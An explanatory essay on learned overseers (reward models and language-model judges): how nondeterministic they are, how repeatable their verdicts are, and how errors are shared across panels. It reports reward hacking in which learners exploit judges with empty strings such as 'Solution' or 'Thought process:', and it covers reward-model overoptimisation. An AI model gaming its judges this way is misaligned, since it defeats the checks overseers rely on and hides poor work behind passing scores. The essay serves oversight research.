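People can't score every answer in a large training run, so developers usually use a model to score them. A *reward model*, trained on people's comparisons of answers, takes a question and an answer and returns a number. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose language model that takes the same input, along with instructions, and writes a verdict. In IDA, the human predictor H′ takes over H's part of the work. How well these learned overseers fit the deterministic model depends on which parts of them are random.

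### Where the randomness comes from

Once training stops, a model's weights are fixed, and computing an output from an input involves no chance. In principle, a reward model therefore always gives the same answer the same score, even if that score is wrong. A language-model judge also involves no chance when it computes a probability for each possible next word, but a program then uses those probabilities to draw each word at random. A judge that reasons for a page before its verdict goes through hundreds of these draws, and an early one can change everything after it.

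In practice, the judge's output varies even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely word and should therefore be deterministic. The AI company Thinking Machines explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers round after each addition, so the order of adding matters. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and its software chooses the order of addition to suit the batch size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. An operator who knew the whole batch could reproduce the output exactly, but it looks random to a single user.

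Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true. With software that kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model.

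Rounding changes only the last digits of a reward model's score, so it matters when two answers have nearly equal scores. It can change a judge's wording only where two words are almost equally likely, but the text after that point may differ greatly.

Developers also introduce variation when they reword the judge's instructions or keep training a reward model alongside the learner. Asking for a score twice in a row won't reveal this variation, because the prompt and the weights stay the same between the two calls. An error that depends on the prompt or the weights lasts until someone changes them.

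### How often judges repeat their verdicts

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each on the same material, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. On the SummaC benchmark, a judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, it picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha,

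α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.8. The last three columns show how well each judge's SummaC verdicts matched human labels, as the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | α, SummaC | α, MT-Bench | One run | Majority of three | No sampling |
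|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the most repeatable judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. When three runs aren't unanimous, at most one of the three pairs agrees, so two Qwen3 runs agreed at most 74% of the time on average. People repeated their labels on difficult texts about as often after two weeks, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Repeatability also depends on the criterion. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were fairly stable on coherence and factual consistency but very unstable on fluency.

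A judge at temperature 0 varies much less. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, used GPT-4o Mini with temperature 0 and a fixed seed to score 200 samples per task ten times. The scores still had a typical standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. When three judges from different companies scored the same samples, the standard deviation between them was 0.100 to 0.221. One judge's variation across repeated runs can therefore account for only about 6% to 18% of the variance between judges.

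The rest comes from differences in the judges' standards, which would persist if the judges were rerun. When scoring whether answers were faithful to their source, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score on 90% of samples. It marked down answers whose causal links weren't explicit in the source, even when the answers matched the reference exactly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that a reader could infer.

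*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* gives an extreme case of consistent but inaccurate judging. Two small models each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B to 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine people, who agreed closely with one another. LLaMA scored answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen 9.5 points. LLaMA's scores typically varied by 0.28 points between runs but differed from the human average by 27.7, about a hundred times as much. Measuring the judges' consistency would not have revealed these errors. The answers came from a small GPT-2 model, so the judges might do better on more ordinary material.

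These percentages are compatible with the low coefficients in *Rating Roulette* because alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score can repeat its scores often and still have a low alpha.

### What sampling the judge again can recover

On yes-or-no questions, voting can't lower a judge's error rate, averaged over all inputs, by more than the rate at which two runs disagree. Where e(x) is below one half, a majority vote over unlimited runs reduces the error probability from e(x) to zero, and two runs disagree with probability 2e(x)(1 − e(x)), which is at least e(x). Where e(x) is above one half, voting increases the error probability.

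For two labels, chance disagreement is at most 50%, so Qwen3's alpha of 0.79 on SummaC means that two of its runs disagreed on at most 10.6% of summaries. Its error rate was 20.6%, so roughly 10% of its verdicts would still be wrong no matter how often one ran it. This figure is approximate because the accuracy measure weights both kinds of summary equally and alpha doesn't. Taking the majority verdict of three runs lowered the error rate by 1.2 points. If Qwen3 had been equally likely to err on every summary, the same vote would have cut the error rate from 20.6% to 11.0%.

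Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off sampling makes judges less accurate. The losses in the table are only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between single runs, so this is weak evidence. But there is reason to expect a judge without sampling to be less accurate than a majority vote over many sampled runs. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of starting a line of reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict, and a 30% chance of starting each of two others that lead to the right one. Without sampling, it always follows the most likely line and is always wrong. With sampling, it is right 60% of the time, and the majority vote is almost always right.

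Repeated sampling can also make a judge prefer the wrong answer more consistently. Suppose a good answer deserves a score of 0.7 and gets 0.7 on average, while a bad answer deserves 0.3 but gets 0.8 on average because of a flaw in the judge. Each score varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The bad answer wins 64% of the time in a single comparison, and 96% of the time when 25 scores are averaged for each answer. A learner trained on these scores as rewards averages them over many training steps, so noise slows its learning to exploit the flaw but doesn't remove the flaw.

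### Answers that reliably fool judges

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding such a flaw when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, the correct answer and the learner's response, and assessed whether the response matched the answer. The learner's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens as it stopped solving problems and instead wrote openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted.

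They then tested ten empty responses on many judges and five sets of questions. Some were phrases like these, in several languages, and others were a colon, a full stop or a blank space. The table shows how often each judge mistakenly accepted them, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
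| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this, because on normal responses Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 versus 0.90). Larger models also didn't reliably make fewer false acceptances. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined good accuracy with fairly few false acceptances, but the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may reject these particular strings.

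The percentages are shares of questions, so they don't show whether a judge would accept the same string on the same question twice. This hardly matters for a learner, because a string that is accepted on enough questions can still beat honest work. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" on 90.9% of a set of competition problems, so a learner that can solve fewer than nine in ten of them gets more reward by writing that word than by trying to solve them.

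Zhao and colleagues also tried having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five runs. For Qwen2.5-72B, average false acceptances fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, though on grade-school arithmetic they rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, they rose on that set from 12.8% to 87.6%. The experiment changed the prompt and the number of runs together, but their effects can be partly separated. If the runs are independent, a five-way majority vote can multiply an average error rate by at most 1.2, so a single reasoning run of the smaller judge must have accepted the empty responses at least 73% of the time. The reasoning prompt therefore caused most of the increase, and voting could not have corrected it.

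### Optimising a reward model too far

Researchers studied the same problem in reward models before language-model judges became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised learners against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called *overoptimisation*.

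They measured how far a learner had moved by d, the square root of its Kullback–Leibler divergence from where it started. If the learner writes n answers and keeps the one that scores highest, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score is close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. With reinforcement learning the fit is d(α − β log d). For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when the learner picks from about 1,400 answers, and choosing from a million lowers it to 1.02.

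Scattered errors alone wouldn't produce this fall. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, and the error has half the standard deviation, choosing higher-scoring answers still raises true quality, on average by 80% of the increase in score, however selective one is. For the gold score to fall, the errors must be larger or more harmful among the highest-scoring answers, as they are when a learner finds something like "Solution".

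The gold model also defined what counted as good in these experiments, so the fall came from errors the smaller models introduced, not from bias in the labeller. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the decline. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw, and the fine-tuned verifier that learned to reward an opening brace, show that language-model judges had the same problem even when they were given the correct answer.

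### What a model learns from inconsistent people

With human labels, a reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, and a common formula links its scores r to the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The best-fitting difference in score is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the better answer. If they prefer it 90% of the time, the difference is log 9, or 2.2. If a random fifth of the labels then flip, the better answer wins 74% of the time and the difference shrinks to 1.05. The difference is still positive, so the model ranks the better answer first every time, which can make it more reliable than the people who trained it.

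Errors that most people share have the opposite effect. If 70% prefer the worse answer because it sounds more confident, the difference is −0.85, no matter how many labels there are.

Random errors average out only when there are enough labels. Suppose people misjudge a certain kind of answer 30% of the time, at random, and the model follows the majority of its labels for that kind. It learns the wrong order 2.6% of the time with 21 labels and 16.3% of the time with five. Once it has learned the wrong order, the model repeats the error every time, whereas a person who misjudged such an answer would probably get it right on a second look. Real reward models pool information across similar answers, which reduces this risk, but some kinds of answer will always be rare in the data.

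Such an error repeats only in that one model. A second model trained on fresh labels would probably score this kind of answer correctly.

### Replacing the person in IDA

H′ learns from records of what H did at each step, so all of this applies to it. Suppose a human H takes three kinds of step, each with a yes-or-no answer. On 95% of steps, H slips at random 5% of the time. On 3%, H has a misconception and is wrong 70% of the time. The remaining 2% are unusual steps that H handles as well as the ordinary ones, but they rarely appear in the records, and H′ has learned to always answer them wrongly. On all other steps, H′ has learned H's behaviour perfectly.

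| Who takes the step | Wrong once | Wrong after three votes | Chance that a failure repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 7.0% | 3.1% | 25% |
| H′, sampling its answers | 8.9% | 5.0% | 42% |
| H′, giving its likeliest answer | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

H′ at its most predictable gives better single answers than H. It no longer slips, but the misconception that caused errors 70% of the time in H now causes them every time, and H′ also makes new errors on unusual steps. Its remaining errors recur on every run, so voting over its answers removes none of them, whereas a vote over three of H's answers would clearly beat it. H′ was justified by the human labour it saves, but using it gives up the option of removing errors by repetition. Some of the saved labour would be well used in having H check the steps that least resemble those in the records.

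The unusual steps will probably become more common as training goes on. Early records show H working with a weak X, while a later X returns long, competent subanswers to harder questions, so H′ needs new records to predict what H would do with them. If distillation uses reward, the learner also has an incentive to steer towards the steps H′ gets wrong.

### Panels of different models

Asking several different models seems to avoid this, since each has its own training and its own mistakes. The gain depends on how closely the mistakes match. If n judges' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as

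n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, the 20 models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models would barely raise this number. The true number may be somewhat higher, because every model's error was measured against the same human rating, so any quirk in that rating adds the same error to all the models.

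Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

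More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On the first leaderboard, a pair of models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average gave the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions both got wrong, while coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. In the second, a shared company or architecture mattered more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured similarity differently and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Part of the pattern could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

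A vote among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. When all 37 models choose the same wrong answer, the vote gives a developer no sign of the error.

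Shared mistakes are especially damaging when the judge is similar to the learner. Suppose each answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on about 1.3%. If instead both are wrong on 10% and agree in 60% of those cases, the judge accepts a wrong answer on 6%. Kim and colleagues found this effect when models used their own answers to grade other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A learner trained on these grades gets the highest reward by giving the same answers as the judge.

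How a developer combines judges' verdicts can matter more than the number of judges. On the competition problems, LLaMA3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA3-8B accepted the word "Solution" 90.0%, 90.9% and 81.4% of the time. A majority vote of the three would accept it on at least 81% of problems, regardless of how their acceptances overlap. o1 accepted it on only 0.5%, so a rule that also required o1's agreement would accept it on at most 0.5%. But such a veto also blocks every good answer that the strictest judge rejects, and the developer has to include a judge without the flaw before knowing what the flaw is.

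Ensembles of reward models have a similar limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that combining reward models reduced overoptimisation, and that this worked better when the models were pretrained separately than when only their fine-tuning differed. Some overoptimisation remained because all the models shared some errors. Separate training runs on the same human labels vary the errors that come from training but leave the errors in the labels unchanged.

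### Changing the prompt or retraining the judge

If a prompt causes a repeatable error, changing the prompt can remove it. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the correct answer, its false acceptance rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where judges often need to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Choosing between the two prompts at random would have made the arithmetic error random too, but an empty response would still have earned reward 44% of the time, so always using the better prompt is preferable for arithmetic.

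Retraining worked more broadly. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 responses, each cut off after the first sentence and marked wrong, to an existing dataset of 160,000 graded responses. Qwen2.5-7B trained on the combined data accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and never more than 2.9%, even though none of the ten was in the training data. Its agreement with human graders remained at 0.90. However, most of the improvement came from the original examples. Training the same base model on those alone reduced its acceptance of empty responses from 12.6% to 1.1%.

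Testing a judge against ten known strings gives little evidence about what a learner would find by searching. A search for phrases with similar meanings found "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted on 16% of arithmetic questions. Testing a retrained judge therefore requires training a learner against it for a long time while people or a stronger judge check a sample of the learner's outputs.

Retraining the reward model repeatedly during a run lets people correct flaws as the learner's search makes them more common. In the earlier example, a flawed answer starts as one in a thousand and its odds grow by 4% a round. People who check 200 answers at the start have an 18% chance of seeing it. After 100 rounds it makes up about 5% of answers, so they will see about ten in a sample of the same size. They can label these as bad and train the reward model on them before the flawed answer becomes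 dominant. This works only if the learner exploits flaws gradually and people recognise the bad answer when they see it. If it fools them too, each update trains the reward model to give it a higher score.

### How deterministic a learned overseer is

A frozen reward model is a deterministic overseer, apart from rounding. A sampled judge is random, but for a learner trained by reward it is almost equivalent to a deterministic one, because a judge that accepts a given answer with probability a gives the same average score as a frozen reward model that always returns a. The difference matters when a single verdict has consequences of its own, such as when an agent can try repeatedly to pass a gate.

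A person also has an average verdict, but human judges come in pools, and rotating them averages out their individual blind spots. A language-model judge is the same judge every time it is asked, so its individual blind spots affect the learner exactly as an error shared by all humans would. Other models have different blind spots, but the measured correlations suggest that a pool of models is far less varied than its size implies.

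A developer should therefore treat a learned overseer as deterministic by default, and treat disagreement between its runs as a sign of a close call, which extra samples can settle with little compute. The evidence on repeatability comes mostly from judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and newer judges may vary more or less from run to run. Lower variation would bring them closer to the deterministic model, but it would not show how many fixed errors they have.
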